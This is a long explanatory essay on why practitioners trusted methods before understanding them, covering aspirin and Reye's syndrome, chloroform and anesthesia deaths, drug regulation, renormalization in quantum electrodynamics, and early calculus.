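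Writers give different dates for when aspirin's mechanism became clear because, as with fermentation, the dates belong to different questions: what aspirin blocks, where it attaches, how the attachment works, and whether that is all the drug does. The Nobel Prize's page on Vane gives 1971. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* credits Philip Majerus and his collaborators with working out the molecular details in the mid-1970s, using aspirin with a radioactive acetyl group. Loll, Picot and Garavito (1995), in *The structural basis of aspirin activity*, published a crystal structure of the enzyme after treating it with a close relative of aspirin. It showed that the acetyl group obstructs the enzyme's channel without distorting the enzyme. By then researchers had found a second form of the enzyme, COX-2, with a slightly wider channel. *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy*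 (2024) lists at least five pathways that aspirin can affect and concludes that its mechanism is "still unclear".

Drug companies used the difference between the channels in the COX-1 and COX-2 enzymes to design painkillers that block only COX-2 and spare the stomach. One of them, rofecoxib, turned out to raise the risk of heart attacks. Its designers knew which enzyme it blocked, but only a clinical trial persuaded them of the danger, and Merck withdrew the drug in 2004.

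### The doses of 1918

Doctors could not have worked out how much aspirin is too much from knowing about COX, because the limit depends largely on how fast the body gets rid of the drug. They had no way to measure the drug in the blood until the 1940s.

Karen Starko argues in *Salicylates and Pandemic Influenza Mortality, 1918–1919* (2009) that doctors poisoned some of their patients with aspirin during the influenza pandemic. On October 5, 1918, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* recommended a gram every three hours until symptoms eased, or 8 grams a day. Other advice of the time, if followed around the clock, came to as much as 31 grams a day. In 1977, an advisory panel of the US Food and Drug Administration set the maximum safe dose at 4 grams a day.

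With most drugs, doubling the daily dose roughly doubles the amount that builds up in the body. By the panel's calculations, going from 2 to 4 grams of aspirin a day raises that amount from 1.3 grams to 5.3. The reason is that the body's main ways of removing salicylate have a limited capacity. In the simplest model, the amount in the body, A, settles where removal matches the daily dose, R:

R = V × A/(K + A), which gives A = K × R/(V − R)

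Here V is the most the body can remove in a day, and K is the amount at which it removes half of that. As R approaches V, A grows without limit. The panel's two figures fit this formula if V is about 5.9 grams. At 8 grams a day, the drug would keep accumulating for as long as the patient took it. The model is too simple, since the kidneys also remove some of the drug, but it shows why a dose only twice the safe maximum could be so dangerous. Scientists worked out this behavior in the 1960s.

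Doctors had an empirical rule for large doses. In rheumatic fever they raised the dose until the patient showed signs of poisoning, such as nausea or ringing in the ears, and then reduced it. Starko notes that the advice for influenza generally left out the reduction. The rule had worked because doctors could tell the effects of the drug from those of the disease. That was almost impossible in 1918, because severe aspirin poisoning and severe influenza both cause rapid breathing, confusion and fluid in the lungs.

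The number of people who died of this is much less certain. Starko suggests that if 3 percent of patients on these doses developed fluid in the lungs, aspirin might account for a significant proportion of the deaths. The 3 percent represents one of 33 patients with high blood levels of the drug in a 1948 study, although a later study found the condition in 6 of 56 poisoned adults. *Questioning the Salicylates and Influenza Pandemic Mortality Hypothesis in 1918–1919* (Noymer, Carreon and Johnson, 2010) points out that the pandemic killed about 0.5 percent of Americans but about 2.5 percent of the world's population. At least 18.5 million people died in India, most of them peasants who surely had no aspirin. *Time from Illness Onset to Death, 1918 Influenza and Pneumococcal Pneumonia* (Klugman, Astley and Lipsitch, 2009) found that soldiers typically died about ten days after falling ill, which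 fits bacterial pneumonia. This is a weaker objection, because Starko thinks fluid in the lungs may have made bacterial infection more likely. Aspirin cannot explain why the pandemic was so deadly worldwide. It probably killed some American patients, but nobody can say how many without records of what each one took.

### Counting cases of Reye's syndrome

In 1963 doctors in Australia described 21 children who had developed brain and liver damage, 17 of whom died. The illness, now called Reye's syndrome, usually follows influenza or chickenpox. *Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions* traces the suspicion of aspirin to a 1965 letter based on cases at one hospital. Most of the children with the syndrome had taken aspirin, but this was weak evidence, because up to 70 percent of American children with feverish colds and flu took it. To test the suspicion, researchers had to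 compare the children who had the syndrome with similar children who did not.

The first such comparison, in Arizona, had only seven patients. Ohio's health department ran a larger one, which the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) described in *Reye Syndrome* in November 1980. Researchers compared 98 patients with 160 children from the same classrooms or neighborhoods who had a similar illness at about the same time. Ninety-seven percent of the patients had taken aspirin or a related drug, compared with 71 percent of the other children. After allowing for fever and other symptoms, they estimated that these drugs multiplied the risk of Reye syndrome by about 11, with a margin of error of 2.7 to 47.5.

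Critics reasonably objected that parents of a gravely ill child might remember giving medicine better than other parents did. But then the patients' parents should also have reported more acetaminophen (paracetamol), and they reported half as much, 16 percent against 32. Critics also suggested that sicker children may have been given more aspirin, but fever did not account for the difference in aspirin use. The aspirin industry, the White House budget office and the executive committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics still had doubts, and the government put off a decision on warning labels until it had run a better study. The pilot for that study found an even stronger association, and the FDA required the labels in 1986.

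Many parents had already stopped giving children aspirin because of the publicity about Reye's syndrome. The CDC reported in 1999 that cases had fallen from 555 in 1980 to fewer than 37 a year since 1987. Nearly a third of the patients had died. The government's main study covered 70 hospitals but found only 33 cases that met its criteria, because the disease was disappearing.

Vane had explained aspirin's main effect nine years before the Ohio results, but his discovery gave nobody a reason to expect them. Regulators acted without waiting for a mechanism, and *Potentially Hazardous Drugs in the Paediatric ICU* (2026) still describes the exact cause of the syndrome as unknown.

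### Why chloroform killed

William Morton, a Boston dentist, demonstrated ether anesthesia in 1846. The following year James Young Simpson introduced chloroform in Edinburgh, and many surgeons preferred it because it was more convenient. In January 1848 fifteen-year-old Hannah Greener inhaled chloroform to have a toenail removed and died within minutes. More deaths followed, many in minor operations.

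Surgeons in London thought the risk of death from chloroform was trivial, according to an 1867 letter from the Chicago surgeon Edmund Andrews, reprinted as *Ratio of Deaths from Chloroform*. They generally relied on a handbook that put the risk at one death in 17,000, and one of them said that chloroform was safer than riding in a railroad car. In *The Relative Dangers of Anæsthesia by Chloroform and Ether* (1870), Andrews explained that such estimates were unreliable because they divided the published deaths by a guess at the total number of operations, and a surgeon who has killed a patient "does not feel in a mood for publishing it". He spent three years collecting figures from hospitals and other sources that could give him both the deaths and the total uses. He found 43 deaths in 117,078 uses of chloroform, or one in 2,723, and 4 in 92,815 uses of ether, or one in 23,204.

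Andrews based ether's rate on only four deaths, and he had to decide which deaths to blame on the ether. He rejected four others, such as that of a man whose leg a locomotive had crushed. Counting all eight would make ether's rate one in 11,600, still less than a quarter of chloroform's. A surgeon in 1870 could therefore have chosen the safer drug without knowing how either worked, but many went on using chloroform. At a surgical congress in Berlin, a committee reported 17 deaths in 32,723 uses of chloroform during 1893, or one in 1,924.

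Doctors argued about whether chloroform killed by stopping the breathing or the heart. James Syme, an Edinburgh surgeon, had taught that it was perfectly safe if the person giving it watched the breathing closely. His former student Edward Lawrie became a surgeon in Hyderabad, India, and persuaded the government of its ruler, the Nizam, to pay for a test. *The Hyderabad Commission on the Action of Chloroform* (1889) reports that in experiments on 141 dogs, the heart never failed until after the breathing had stopped. Other researchers did not believe this, so the Nizam's government offered £1,000 for the *Lancet*, a London medical journal, to send a representative. The *Lancet* sent Lauder Brunton, who thought that chloroform could paralyze the heart. A second commission experimented on another 430 animals and reached the same conclusion as the first, and Brunton agreed.

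*A Note Concerning the Action of Chloroform* makes a good objection to the commission's reasoning. Chloroform killed about one patient in 3,000, and the commission used about 500 animals. If animals died at the same rate, the commission had only about a 15 percent chance of seeing even one such death. It saw many deaths, but mostly because it gave the animals too much chloroform. It established how an overdose kills, then applied that finding to patients who had died after a few breaths.

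Charles Kidd wrote in *On the Nature of Death from Chloroform* (1860) that patients seemed to tolerate large operations under chloroform better than small ones, and another doctor had noticed the same "apparent anomaly". In 1911 the English doctor A. G. Levy explained it. He gave cats a little chloroform and then injected adrenaline, a hormone the body releases in fright. Their hearts went into ventricular fibrillation, in which the muscle quivers and pumps no blood. Deeply anesthetized cats were much less susceptible. The patients most at risk were therefore frightened people who had breathed only a little chloroform for a minor operation. Watching a patient's breathing would not prevent fibrillation, and a nervous surgeon who kept the dose low might make it more likely.

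Levy had explained why chloroform sometimes killed, but he still did not know how it makes people unconscious.

### Anesthetics and olive oil

Substances as different as ether, chloroform and the gas xenon all work as anesthetics, although they have little in common chemically. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton, working separately, found something that they do share. The more readily a substance dissolves in olive oil, the less of it an animal needs to become unconscious. Modern anesthetists measure potency by the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when the surgeon cuts. Multiply this by the drug's solubility in oil, and the answer is nearly the same for many anesthetics:

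concentration needed × solubility in oil ≈ constant

In standard textbooks, nitrous oxide has an anesthetic pressure of 1.04 atmospheres and an oil/gas partition coefficient of 1.4, which multiply to about 1.5. The values for halothane are 0.0075 atmospheres and 224, which multiply to about 1.7. Halothane is almost 140 times as potent as nitrous oxide, yet the two products differ by only about 15 percent.

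The Meyer–Overton correlation is an empirical rule, but people understandably took it for an explanation. Nerve cells have membranes made of fatty molecules called lipids, so a substance that dissolves in oil should also dissolve in the membrane and perhaps disrupt it. *General Anesthetics* (2025) describes one version of this idea, in which the bulky molecules make the membrane swell. The correlation predicts the potency of an untried gas fairly well, but it does not explain what the gas does in the membrane or why some oily substances fail to work as anesthetics at all.

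Nicholas Franks and William Lieb, two biophysicists in London, undermined the membrane theory in 1984. They purified luciferase, the protein that makes fireflies glow, until no lipids remained, then added a wide range of anesthetics. The drugs dimmed the glow at about the same concentrations that put animals to sleep. The link between an anesthetic's strength and how well it dissolves in oil could therefore arise just as well if the drug fits into an oily pocket in a protein. In 1991 they tested the two mirror-image forms of the anesthetic isoflurane, which dissolve equally well in lipids, and found that one had a stronger effect on certain proteins in nerve cells. Later researchers bred mice with a single change in one brain receptor and found that the injected anesthetics propofol and etomidate were much less effective on them.

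That is good evidence that proteins matter, at least for those drugs, but *A Comparative Study of Common Anesthetics Propofol, Sevoflurane, Isoflurane and Ketamine* (2025) still presents the lipid and protein theories as competing. In *Single-Molecule and Super-Resolution Diffusion Quantification Unveils Reversible Enhancement of Lipid-Membrane Diffusivity*, Jepson, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that surgical doses of anesthetics made molecules drift faster through the membranes of living cells, and that the effect correlated with the drugs' potency. This counters a standard objection to the lipid theory, that such doses barely alter a membrane. Both theories may be partly right. *Developments in the Study of Inert Gas Biological Effects* (2025) describes a pathway in which chloroform and isoflurane disturb clusters of lipids, which moves an enzyme that then opens a potassium channel.

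Even researchers who think anesthetics act on proteins disagree about which ones. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* (2025) says it is unclear which of the known targets matter most for clinical anesthesia. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) argues for a single target in microtubules, which form part of a cell's skeleton. This is a minority view tied to a speculative theory of consciousness.

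### Why anesthesia became safer

In 1954, Henry Beecher and Donald Todd published the first large modern survey of anesthetic deaths. They followed 599,548 operations at ten American hospitals from 1948 to 1952 and judged that anesthesia had caused or contributed to 384 deaths, about 6.4 per 10,000. An Italian study, *Litigation in Anesthesia and Intensive Care Units*, gives the same rate without a date, as if it were current, but that rate is far too high for a well-equipped hospital today. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* (2016) reports that most recent studies found fewer than one death per 10,000, a half to a third of the rate in the 1980s.

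| Deaths attributed to anesthesia | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Ether, Andrews, 1870 | 0.4 |
| Chloroform, Andrews, 1870 | 3.7 |
| Chloroform, Berlin report, 1893 | 5.2 |
| All anesthetics, Beecher and Todd, 1948–52 | 6.4 |
| Most studies from about 2006 to 2016 | 0 to 0.95 |

Andrews counted only deaths that came almost at once and had no other likely cause, and surgeons now operate on much older and sicker people, so the table does not show that ether is safer than modern anesthesia. Some of the modern evidence is also weak. In a review of Brazilian studies, the death rate fell from 1.75 per 10,000 before 1990 to 0.67 afterward, but the numbers were so small that chance could account for the difference.

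Researchers still don't know how anesthetics cause unconsciousness, so that knowledge can hardly have produced the improvement. The usual explanations are better monitoring, training, drugs and equipment. In 1985, hospitals affiliated with Harvard adopted monitoring standards that required an anesthetist to be present throughout and to check breathing and circulation continually. Among healthier patients, the hospitals recorded ten serious anesthetic accidents in about 757,000 operations before the standards and one in the next 244,000. At the old rate they would have expected only about three in the later period, so the drop is encouraging but could be luck.

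Danish researchers randomly assigned 20,802 patients to have surgery with or without a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Anesthetists noticed far more cases of low oxygen with the device, but about the same number of patients died in each group. If anesthesia kills one patient in 10,000, a trial of that size should contain about two such deaths, too few to show any benefit. A 2024 review of emergency surgery says only that monitoring, better drugs, cleaner technique and care after the operation "may have contributed".

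We may learn more from comparing places than from comparing decades. *Perianesthetic death* (Sato, Ida et al., 2020) reports 41 deaths from any cause within 48 hours among 46,378 patients at a Japanese university hospital, or about 9 per 10,000. At two poorly equipped hospitals in Butembo, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 38 of 921 patients died within 24 hours, or about 410 per 10,000. The patients in Butembo may have been much sicker, so the gap does not measure the quality of the anesthesia. But a difference in understanding cannot explain the gap, because doctors in both places know equally little about how anesthetics work.

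Beecher and Todd's survey found death rates several times higher when the anesthetist had used curare, a muscle relaxant. Physiologists had known since the nineteenth century that curare blocks the signal from nerve to muscle, but this did not settle why more patients died. Beecher and Todd suspected that the drug itself was toxic, while critics thought that anesthetists were failing to support the breathing of patients whose muscles it had weakened. If the critics were right, the remedy was better technique, based on the physiology of breathing rather than on an explanation of how drugs cause sleep.

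### What the law asks for

Drug regulators do not require anyone to know how a medicine works. Since 1962, American law has required manufacturers to provide evidence that a drug is safe, and evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that it is effective. Normally this means trials in which chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo or another treatment. The two groups should then be alike in other respects, including ones nobody has thought of, so a large enough difference in their health can be attributed to the drug. Such a trial would have answered the objections to the Ohio study, but giving children aspirin to see whether they got Reye's syndrome would have been unethical.

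Trials are also too small to catch rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers some injury, the true risk could still be as high as about one in 1,000. Reye's syndrome struck about one child in 100,000 each year, so a trial of that size would almost certainly have missed it. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm after they approve a drug, and can order further studies, change the label or withdraw the drug. This works only if somebody suspects the drug and reports the case, and by then some patients will already have been harmed.

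Knowing a drug's mechanism can help a company identify side effects and sometimes lets it shorten or skip the middle phase of testing, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*. The same review gives metformin, a standard diabetes drug, as an example of a medicine whose action is still unclear. In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) classified the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023, or 8.4 percent. For the European Medicines Agency, the figure was 12 of 424, or 2.8 percent. Lau and Seifert think the FDA may be more willing to accept drugs with unclear mechanisms, though the two agencies did not review the same drugs. Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues reported in 2012 that, of all approved drugs, including older ones, 7 percent had no known primary target and up to 18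 percent lacked a well-defined mechanism.

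## Why did physicists trust renormalization before they understood it?

In the 1930s, physicists had a theory of how electrons and light interact, called quantum electrodynamics (QED). Its first approximations were good, but when physicists tried to improve on them, they got infinite answers. In the late 1940s they learned to remove the infinities by a procedure called renormalization, and the results agreed with experiment to more and more decimal places. Nobody gave a satisfactory reason why the procedure worked until the early 1970s.

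The infinities came from the way physicists calculate. Nobody can solve the equations of QED exactly, so physicists write each answer as a series in powers of the fine-structure constant α, which measures the strength of the electric force and is about 1/137. Each further power of α should add a much smaller correction. One of the first corrections describes an electron that emits a photon, a particle of light, and reabsorbs it. The photon can have any energy, however high, so physicists have to add up the contributions from all energies, and the sum is infinite. In 1930 Robert Oppenheimer calculated that this correction would shift the lines in the spectrum of hydrogen by an infinite amount, which contradicted the lines observed with spectroscopes.

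### Bethe's estimate

In the spring of 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford at Columbia University compared two states of the hydrogen atom that should have had exactly the same energy, according to Paul Dirac's equation for the electron. They found a small difference, equivalent to a frequency of about 1,000 megahertz. Lamb reported the result that June at a conference on Shelter Island, New York, and Hans Bethe worked out a theoretical estimate of the difference on the train afterward.

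Bethe used an idea that Hendrik Kramers and others had raised. An electron in empty space also emits and reabsorbs photons, which adds to its energy and so to its mass. In theory that addition is infinite too, but the mass that experimenters measure must already include it. Bethe reasoned as follows:

1. Write down the energy correction for an electron inside a hydrogen atom, which is infinite.
2. Subtract the correction for a free electron, since its measured mass already accounts for that part.
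3. What remains grows only as the logarithm of K, the highest photon energy included.
4. Set K equal to the electron's rest energy, on the guess that a calculation consistent with relativity would get little from photons above it.

This gave

shift = 136 megahertz × ln(K/E)

where E is an average energy for the hydrogen atom. The logarithm came to about 7.6 and the shift to 1,040 megahertz. The modern figure is about 1,058. Step 4 was a guess, but a logarithm forgives bad guesses, and doubling K would have changed the answer by only 9 percent.

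Sin-Itiro Tomonaga in Tokyo, Julian Schwinger at Harvard and Richard Feynman at Cornell each developed a full method that was consistent with relativity. Feynman's method used diagrams and looked so unlike Schwinger's equations that many physicists doubted the two were the same theory. In 1949 Freeman Dyson showed that they were. He also argued that at every order of the series, physicists could absorb all the infinities into the electron's mass and charge, which they could take from experiment. Everything else they calculated would then be finite.

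### A worked example

*Hopf Algebras, Renormalization and Noncommutative Geometry* builds a simple model from the area under the curve 1/(y + c) from y = 0 to infinity, which is infinite for any positive c. Stopping at a cutoff of y = 1,000 gives an area of 6.909 for c = 1 and 6.217 for c = 2, a difference of 0.692. With a cutoff of a million, the areas are 13.816 and 13.122, and the difference is 0.693. Both areas grow without limit as the cutoff rises, but the difference between them approaches a fixed value.

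Renormalization applies this to a measurable quantity. Imagine two particles that collide at energy E. The scattering amplitude, A, is a number whose square gives the probability that they scatter. To second order it might be

A(E) = g₀ − b g₀² ln(Λ/E)

Here g₀ is the strength of the interaction as it appears in the equations, b is a known constant, and Λ is a cutoff, the highest energy included in the sums. *Renormalisation in Quantum Field Theory* (2019) derives an amplitude of this kind for one of the simplest theories with interactions. *A hint of renormalization* proves that the logarithm must appear in every renormalizable theory whose interaction strength has no units.

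The formula seems useless, because nobody knows g₀ and the answer depends on an arbitrary Λ. But an experimenter can measure the amplitude at one energy, μ. Call the result g:

g = g₀ − b g₀² ln(Λ/μ)

Solving for g₀, and leaving out terms in g³ and higher because g is small, gives

g₀ = g + b g² ln(Λ/μ)

Now put this into the formula for A(E):

A(E) = g + b g² ln(Λ/μ) − b g² ln(Λ/E) = g + b g² ln(E/μ)

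The cutoff has dropped out. If b = 0.1 and the experimenter measures g = 0.1 at energy μ, the predicted amplitude at ten times μ is 0.1023. With a cutoff at a thousand times μ, g₀ would have to be about 0.107, and with a cutoff at a million times μ, about 0.114, but the prediction is the same. Further terms contain more logarithms, and the difficult part of Dyson's argument was showing that the same substitution removes the cutoff from those too.

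Feynman was still impressed by this decades later. In *Feynman Lectures on the Strong Interactions* (2020), transcribed from a course he taught at the end of his life, he explains that physicists can change the cutoff and the interaction strength together so that the choice of cutoff doesn't matter. "That's the miracle of this theory, and that's why we have a theory," he told the class.

### Dirac, Feynman and Dyson object

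Dirac never accepted renormalization. He had himself introduced a "delta function" that mathematicians of the time could not justify, but he thought renormalization went too far. In a 1975 lecture he said that "sensible mathematics involves neglecting a quantity when it is small," not because it is infinitely large and unwanted. In the worked example, everything is finite as long as Λ is finite. But physicists in 1950 wanted a theory that held at all energies, so they had to let Λ grow without limit, which makes g₀ grow without limit too.

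Feynman called renormalization "a dippy process" in his popular book *QED* (1985), and he suspected that it was not mathematically legitimate. He had shared a Nobel Prize for it twenty years earlier. He complained that the need for such tricks had kept anyone from proving quantum electrodynamics consistent.

Dyson raised a different problem in 1952. He argued that even if renormalization makes every term in the series finite, the series as a whole has no finite sum. If it had one for some small positive value of α, then by a standard theorem it would also have one for small negative values. But if α were negative, like charges would attract. Pairs of electrons and positrons (their positively charged counterparts) could then appear out of empty space, with the electrons gathering in one place and the positrons in another. The energy needed to make the particles grows with their number, while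 the energy released by their attraction grows roughly with the square of the number. With enough particles, the process would release more energy than it used, and empty space would collapse. The series therefore has no sensible answer to add up to when α is negative, so it cannot converge when α is positive either.

Dyson's argument that the series diverges is not a rigorous proof, but physicists generally accept it. The divergence does little harm in practice, because the terms should shrink until somewhere around the 137th and then begin to grow. If the nth term were n!/137ⁿ, for example, the smallest would be about 10⁻⁵⁸, far below anything an experiment could detect. Physicists can stop before the terms grow, though this leaves open what exact quantity they are approximating.

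### The electron's magnetic moment

Physicists put up with all this because the answers were right. The best evidence comes from the electron's magnetic moment, its strength as a magnet. Dirac's equation gives a value of exactly 1 in the usual units, where the moment is written as g/2 (this g is unrelated to the interaction strength above). In 1948 Schwinger calculated the first correction, α/2π, which adds about 0.00116. Polykarp Kusch and Henry Foley had just measured an excess of 0.00119, with an uncertainty of 0.00005.

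The next correction shows that a wrong calculation can agree with experiment. In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll published the α² term, which brought the prediction to 1.001145. Two years later a new measurement gave 1.001146, with an uncertainty of 0.000012. The values matched closely, but the calculation contained mistakes. A 1956 measurement disagreed with the prediction, and in 1957 Charles Sommerfield and André Petermann independently found the correct term, which was only about a ninth as large.

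The series now works like this, using the modern value of α and leaving out some very small effects of other particles:

| Calculation | g/2 |
|---|---|
| Dirac's equation | 1 |
| With the α term | 1.001161409732 |
| With the α² term | 1.001159637427 |
| With the α³ term | 1.001159652231 |
| Measured value, 2022 | 1.001159652181 |

Toichiro Kinoshita and his collaborators carried the calculation to the α⁵ term, which involves 12,672 Feynman diagrams. *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (2022) reports a measured value of 1.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits, or 1.3 parts in 10¹³. The experimenters suspended a single electron in a magnetic field and cooled it to its lowest quantum states. To avoid bias, they didn't compare their result with any prediction or earlier measurement until they had finished.

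The measured and predicted values of the electron's magnetic moment agree to about 1 part in 10¹². *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2025) calls this the most precise confrontation of any theory with experiment. Physicists cannot make the test much sharper without a better value of the fine-structure constant, α, which they have to get from other experiments, and two of those conflict. *Driven One-Particle Quantum Cyclotron* (2020) reports that one value of α gave a prediction 2.4 standard deviations from the magnetic moment as then measured, while another gave one 1.6 standard deviations off in the opposite direction.

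A single number could match experiment by luck, as it did in 1952, but renormalized QED also accounts for the Lamb shift and many other quantities. The worked example implies that the strength of an interaction changes with energy, and experimenters have seen this too. α is about 1/137 at everyday energies, but about 1/128 in collisions at around 90 billion electronvolts.

### Wilson averages over short distances

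Kenneth Wilson, a physicist at Cornell, found out why renormalization works while he was also thinking about magnets. One can picture a magnet as a grid of atoms, each of which points up or down and influences its neighbors. Leo Kadanoff had suggested in 1966 that one might treat small blocks of atoms as if they were single atoms. In the early 1970s Wilson turned this into a method of calculation, the renormalization group:

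1. Divide the grid into small blocks.
2. Replace each block with one average magnet, and work out how the blocks must influence each other for the large-scale behavior to stay the same.
3. Shrink the picture until the blocks are as close together as the atoms were, and repeat.

Each round removes the finest remaining detail and changes the strengths of the interactions. Most interactions fade quickly. One that loses three-quarters of its effect each time the distance doubles is about a million times weaker after ten doublings, when the distance is about a thousand times greater. A few interactions grow or fade only logarithmically, and these alone determine what happens at long distances.

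Wilson's method solved an old puzzle about why substances with almost nothing in common behave alike near a critical temperature. As carbon dioxide approaches the temperature at which its liquid and vapor become indistinguishable, the difference in their densities vanishes as a power of the remaining temperature difference. Some magnets lose their magnetism according to the same power. Wilson's method showed why the power doesn't depend on the chemistry, and physicists could use the method to calculate it.

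The cutoff in QED is like the spacing between atoms. It marks the shortest distance the theory tries to describe, and nobody needs to know what happens below it. *What is Renormalization?* shows that one can compensate for lowering the cutoff by adjusting the charge and mass in the equations. The low-energy predictions stay the same apart from small errors, which shrink as the square of the cutoff grows. Bethe took the electron's mass from experiment, and that measured value accounted for short-distance physics he knew nothing about. The Higgs boson and the particles that carry the weak nuclear force, for example, change the electron's magnetic moment by only about 3 parts in 10¹⁴, so Schwinger could get the right answer in 1948 without knowing they existed.

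Wilson's account meets the definition of an explanation used here because it also lets physicists predict when the procedure should fail. They now regard QED as an effective field theory, one that is accurate only below a certain energy. Its errors grow roughly as (E/Λ)², where E is the energy of the process and Λ is the energy at which unknown particles or forces come into play, so the theory should break down as E approaches Λ.

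Enrico Fermi's 1930s theory of radioactive beta decay describes four particles meeting at a single point. Physicists thought it defective because renormalization cannot remove its infinities with any fixed number of measurements, yet it worked very well for the decays they could study. At a few hundred billion electronvolts, its simplest formula gives probabilities above 100 percent. It fails there because the particles do not meet at a point but exchange another particle, the W boson, which experimenters discovered in 1983 and whose mass is equivalent to about 80 billion electronvolts of energy. A typical beta decay releases only about a million electronvolts, so Fermi's theory was off by around one part in several billion.

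QED has a similar limit in theory. Adding up the largest terms at every order of the worked example gives an amplitude of g/(1 − b g ln(E/μ)), which becomes infinite at some very high energy. For a world with only electrons and light, the corresponding energy is about 10²⁸⁰ times the electron's rest energy. In the 1950s Lev Landau and his colleagues took this as evidence that the theory was inconsistent. It hardly matters for an effective theory, because other physics takes over at far lower energies.

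### What mathematicians have proved

Wilson's reasoning does not meet mathematicians' standard of rigor, which requires every step to follow from stated definitions and axioms. To them, a quantum field theory exists only if someone can define it without approximation and prove that it satisfies suitable axioms. The usual approach is to put the theory on a grid, shrink the spacing to zero and prove that a sensible theory remains. James Glimm, Arthur Jaffe and others did this in the 1960s and 1970s for some theories in two and three dimensions, including time.

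The real world has four spacetime dimensions, where the problem is much harder. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked construction of a four-dimensional theory, but one whose particles never interact. In 2021 Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that the simplest candidate with interactions, the kind of theory behind the worked example, loses all of them when the grid spacing goes to zero. So at least one theory that physicists can renormalize has no interacting version without a cutoff when it is built from a grid in the standard way.

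Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force that holds protons together, was a better candidate. In 1973 David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer found that its interaction gets weaker as the energy rises, so it avoids Landau's problem. Whether the theory exists in four dimensions was an open question until October 2026, when AI models at OpenAI proved that it does. OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and gave the proof to a committee of five physicists, chaired by Gross, to examine. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, but people still have to judge whether the theorem is the one announced. The formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills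 theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed, but complained that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

Several questions remain open. The Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize also requires a proof that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. Antipov (2026) notes in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that the models did not prove this. No one has shown either that QED exists by itself as an exact theory, and Landau's argument suggests it may not.

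The Standard Model, which combines QED with the two nuclear forces, is also unsettled. Its weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, but on a grid a left-handed particle naturally acquires an unwanted right-handed partner. In October 2026 the physicist Nathaniel Craig proposed a way around this, which Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) describes as a candidate definition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed proof. OpenAI also announced a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, which the committee released in November without assessing it. A critic quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026) objects that it has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it lacks the Higgs field, which gives particles their masses.

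Physicists had used Yang–Mills theory for about fifty years without knowing whether it existed in the mathematicians' sense. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that this seldom mattered because physicists had well-tested approximations and computer simulations. They had even calculated the proton's mass by putting the theory on a grid, and could check the answer against real protons.

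### Is this like a machine nobody can explain?

Renormalization was in some ways like the steam engine. A physicist in 1950 could teach a student to get the right numbers but could not say why the method was legitimate, much as a Cornish engineer could build an efficient engine without knowing what limited its efficiency. Both trusted their methods because they worked. But without an explanation, physicists did not know which theories to trust. Many thought that a theory they could not renormalize must be wrong, which made Fermi's theory look worse than it was. Landau's group was too skeptical of field theory as a whole and wanted to abandon it.

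But QED in 1950 was already a theory in the sense used here, and physicists lacked a justification for only one procedure in it. Its equations came from quantum mechanics and relativity, both of which had passed many other tests. Anyone with the training could repeat each step of a calculation, which is how Sommerfield and Petermann corrected a term whose earlier, wrong value had seemed to agree with experiment. And once physicists had measured the electron's mass and charge, they could predict quantities that nobody had yet measured. Newcomen could not have calculated how much coal his engine would burn, nor Simpson a safe dose of chloroform.

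A neural network is much further from being explained. Physicists fit two numbers to data, but a network's developers fit billions, and they have no independent equations for working out what its answer to a new question should be. Some theorists are using Wilson's methods to look for such equations. For now, the success of renormalization supports trusting an unproved step in a good theory more than it supports trusting a device that has only a record of good performance.

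Physicists could also often see the procedure fail before they relied on it. In the 1950s they tried it on the force between protons and neutrons, where the number corresponding to α is about 15 instead of 1/137. Each correction was liable to be larger than the one before, so they could tell from the calculation not to trust the answer.

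## How did mathematicians get right answers from methods they could not justify?

Mathematicians were once in the same position as the physicists who used renormalization. They relied on calculus for well over a century before anyone could justify it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that mathematicians worked for centuries on "naive" foundations, and that they proved theorems about numbers, sets and infinities without feeling any need to define them precisely. Calculus turned out to be sound, but other methods that looked just as good to the people using them produced false theorems.

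### Infinitesimals

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus in the late seventeenth century to deal with quantities that change. Leibniz's version used infinitesimals, numbers that were supposedly smaller than any ordinary positive number but not zero. To find how fast x² grows as x grows, increase x by an infinitesimal amount dx:

1. x² grows by (x + dx)² − x² = 2x dx + dx².
2. Divide by dx to get the growth per unit of x, which is 2x + dx.
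3. Since dx is negligible, drop it. The answer is 2x.

In 1734 the philosopher and bishop George Berkeley attacked this kind of reasoning in *The Analyst*. Step 2 divides by dx, which is legitimate only if dx is not zero, but step 3 treats dx as zero. Berkeley called such vanishing quantities "the ghosts of departed quantities". Part of his point was that anyone who accepted such reasoning had no business objecting to the mysteries of religion. He did not deny that the answers were right, but he thought they were right because two errors canceled out.

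Mathematicians kept using calculus mostly because they could check its answers without it. For example, the rule for x² gives a growth rate of 6 at x = 3. If x increases from 3 to 3.001, x² increases by 0.006001, or 6.001 per unit of x. For a piece of a parabola, calculus gave the same area that Archimedes had found by other means. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut calculated that Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month, and it did so on March 13.

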